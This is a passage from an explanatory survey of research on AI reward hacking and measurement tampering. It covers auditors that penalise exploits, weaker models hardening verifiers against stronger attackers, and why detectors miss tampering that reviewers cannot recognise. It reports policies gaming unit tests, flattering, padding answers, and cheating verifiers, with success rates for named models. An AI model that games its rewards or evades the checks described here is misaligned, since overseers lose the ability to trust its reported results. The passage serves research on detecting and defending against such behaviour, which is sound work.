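After the contest, the researchers freeze the auditor and use it to train a new policy. They multiply the policy's reward by the auditor's estimate raised to a power, usually 2. In their tests, the average estimate was 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With a power of 2, an answer with an estimate of 0.89 would keep about 79% of its reward, and one with an estimate of 0.21 would keep about 4%.

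With Llama 3.1 8B as the policy, ordinary training raised the rate of gaming code tests from 3.8% to 56.9%. With the auditor, the rate rose only to 18.4%, and the policy solved slightly more problems. The researchers also retrained the reward model once on the hacker's answers, without an auditor. The rate then reached 32.3%, so the auditor reduced gaming more than the hacker's examples alone did.

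The auditor reads the activations of a reward model that doesn't change during training. A policy can therefore change those activations only by writing different answers, whereas the policies in the study by Wong and colleagues were probed on their own activations and shifted them for the same text. But the method requires a learned reward model, which a coding policy scored by ordinary unit tests doesn't have.

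The results also show why the adversary has to explore widely. Auditors transferred much better between flattery and padding than to or from code gaming, including when they guided training. An auditor trained on flattery reduced code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on code gaming reduced it to 19.6%. Hacking spread more easily than the ability to detect it. Training a hacker only to game code tests raised its rate of flattery from 36.2% to 58.7%. A policy might therefore learn a kind of hacking that its auditor was never trained on. A single auditor trained on all three kinds at once gave nearly the same protection as a separate auditor for each.

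The hacker and the final policy start from the same model, so neither is the stronger tamperer. The researchers freeze the auditor on the assumption that ordinary training puts less pressure on it than the hacker did. That assumption is less safe for a more capable policy, which might find exploits that the hacker couldn't.

### Weak models that repair measurements

The clearest test of preparing for stronger models was done on the measurements instead of a detector. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked whether a weaker model could repair a *verifier*, the program that checks an agent's work and assigns its reward, well enough to resist stronger models. They had found that an agent could cheat the verifiers for 409 of 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks.

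They begin by moving the verifier to a separate environment that the agent can't edit and copying over only the files that a solution should produce. Then a weaker model, usually GPT-5.6-Luna, repeats a cycle of attack and repair:

1. One copy of the model tries to get full reward without doing the task. It can read the verifier's code, an advantage meant to make up for its limited ability.
2. If an attack works, another copy proposes a repair.
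3. The repair has to pass a review, accept known honest solutions, and let a fresh copy of the model solve the task honestly.
4. The next attack targets the repaired version.

The cycle runs for up to 15 rounds and usually stops early if three attacks in a row fail. It cost about $1.45 per task on Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

Three stronger models that had played no part in the repairs then attacked 102 of these tasks, three times each. They had no help in one condition and could read the verifier in another. An attack counted as a success only if it earned full reward and GPT-5.6-Sol judged it to be a hack. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

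| Model | Attacks without help, before and after | Attacks with the verifier's code, before and after | Honest attempts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5 → 7.8 | 82.4 → 49.3 | 90.5 → 92.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9 → 12.1 | 99.3 → 63.1 | 93.1 → 91.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2 → 8.2 | 83.3 → 40.2 | 80.7 → 79.1 |

Without help, Opus 5 lost more than four-fifths of its successes. Moving the verifier caused much of this drop, cutting its success rate to 30.1% before any repairs. When Opus 5 could read the code, moving the verifier made almost no difference (96.1%), and the repairs caused nearly all of the drop. After the repairs, it still succeeded in 63.1% of attempts, and at least once on 71.6% of tasks. By reading the code, Opus 5 found weaknesses that Luna, which could also read it, had missed.

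Repeating the cycle worked better than repairing the verifier once. Zeng and colleagues also had the model make a single repair to the separated verifier, based on up to 15 successful attacks. With the usual checks on repairs, Opus 5 attacked it successfully in 83.3% of attempts when it could read the repaired verifier. Without those checks the figure was 72.5%, but honest attempts also succeeded less often (83.0%, compared with 91.2% for the repeated version). Attacks on a repaired verifier expose weaknesses that attacks on the original would not. But the repeated version cost six times as much, so some of its advantage may come from extra computation.

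Later rounds helped less. The success rate of Opus 5 with the code fell by 19 percentage points over the first two rounds and by only 4 over the last five. The weak attacker's access to the code also mattered. When Luna attacked without it, the final verifiers gave little protection, and Opus 5 succeeded in 91.2% of attempts when it had the code.

The results varied between benchmarks. On KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics chips, unaided attacks by Opus 5 fell from 93.1% to zero, but attacks with the code fell only from 98.1% to 81.1%. On SETA, a set of automatically generated tasks, unaided attacks fell from 90.1% to 35.1%, and attacks with the code fell from 98.9% to 74.2%.

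This is good evidence that a weaker model can prepare useful defenses against a stronger one, but not evidence about detectors, because the method makes measurements harder to corrupt and doesn't train anything to recognize tampering. The experiment also didn't measure an equivalent of the transfer loss, since nobody repeated the repairs with Opus 5 as the attacker. The remaining 63.1% might partly reflect Luna's limits and partly reflect verifiers that are hard for any model to repair.

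The stronger models also made only three attempts per task in each condition and didn't learn from them. A policy in reinforcement learning makes far more attempts, and training reinforces the ones that succeed. The policy usually couldn't read the verifier, but it would gradually learn from its rewards what the verifier accepts. Zeng and colleagues suggest continuing the repairs while a policy trains, but leave testing this to future work.

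### Recognizing the newest tampering

Most ways of updating a detector need examples of the latest tampering, which someone must first recognize as tampering. If a stronger policy tampers in ways that reviewers can't identify, that tampering enters the new training data labeled "honest".

Suppose a policy produces 1,000 tampered episodes, and reviewers can recognize 600 of them. They retrain the detector, which now catches 95% of the recognizable kind and 10% of the rest. If the policy keeps behaving the same way, the detector misses 30 recognizable episodes and 360 others. Undetected tampering has fallen by 61%, from 1,000 episodes to 390, but the reviewers think it has fallen by 95%, from 600 to 30, because they count only the episodes they can recognize. Another round of retraining would reduce it very little, since almost all the remaining episodes are of a kind they can't recognize.

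Gemini's failure on the unfamiliar exploit shows how this could happen with an AI reviewer. If Kezendirane had used Gemini to label data for a new detector, all 25 examples of the exploit would have been labeled honest. More detailed explanations alone wouldn't have prevented this, since Gemini often described the extra orders correctly, but someone would still have had to notice that completing them raised the score.

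Deliberate attacks are easier to recognize because developers already have reason to suspect an episode in which a model they told to cheat gets full reward. They still need to rule out an honest solution, and Zeng and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Sol to do this. Zeng and colleagues checked the first 49 environments in which a model judge had reported a hack during their earlier audit and found no false reports, but this check couldn't reveal hacks the judge had missed. Like examples written by people, deliberate attacks are limited to what the attacker can think of.

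Yan and Hewitt exposed some hacks without knowing in advance what they were. They gave a language model several answers with high and low rewards and asked it to describe what the reward favored. They then retrained the policy so that its written reasoning would mention this. The monitor caught 85% of hacks, up from 18%, although the policies still hacked almost as often. The method requires a second training run, and on the comparison task it led to more false alarms on models trained with the correct reward.

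It may work less well for measurement tampering. In the tasks tested, an answer that followed the instructions usually earned less than a hack, so comparing rewards distinguished the two. But a coding policy earns the same reward for fixing its code as for corrupting the tests. High-reward episodes would therefore include both, and a description of what they have in common might only be "all the tests pass".

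Improving the measurements avoids part of the problem, because developers can remove an opportunity to tamper without seeing anyone use it. In another condition of the study by Zeng and colleagues, attackers received a list of publicly known exploits but not the verifier's code. Moving the verifier to its own environment cut Opus 5's success rate in this condition from 95.4% to 18.3%, even though the method hadn't used the list. The old exploits may also have distracted Opus 5 from better ones, since it did worse with the list than without it.

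Wong and colleagues likewise warn that better monitoring is no substitute for designing training environments carefully. But separating the agent from the verifier works best when developers can specify which files a solution should produce and keep everything else out of the agent's reach. KernelBench's verifier has to run the agent's program to time it, so some contact is unavoidable. Separation is harder still for an AI system that runs a company, because it has contact with nearly everything an auditor might check.
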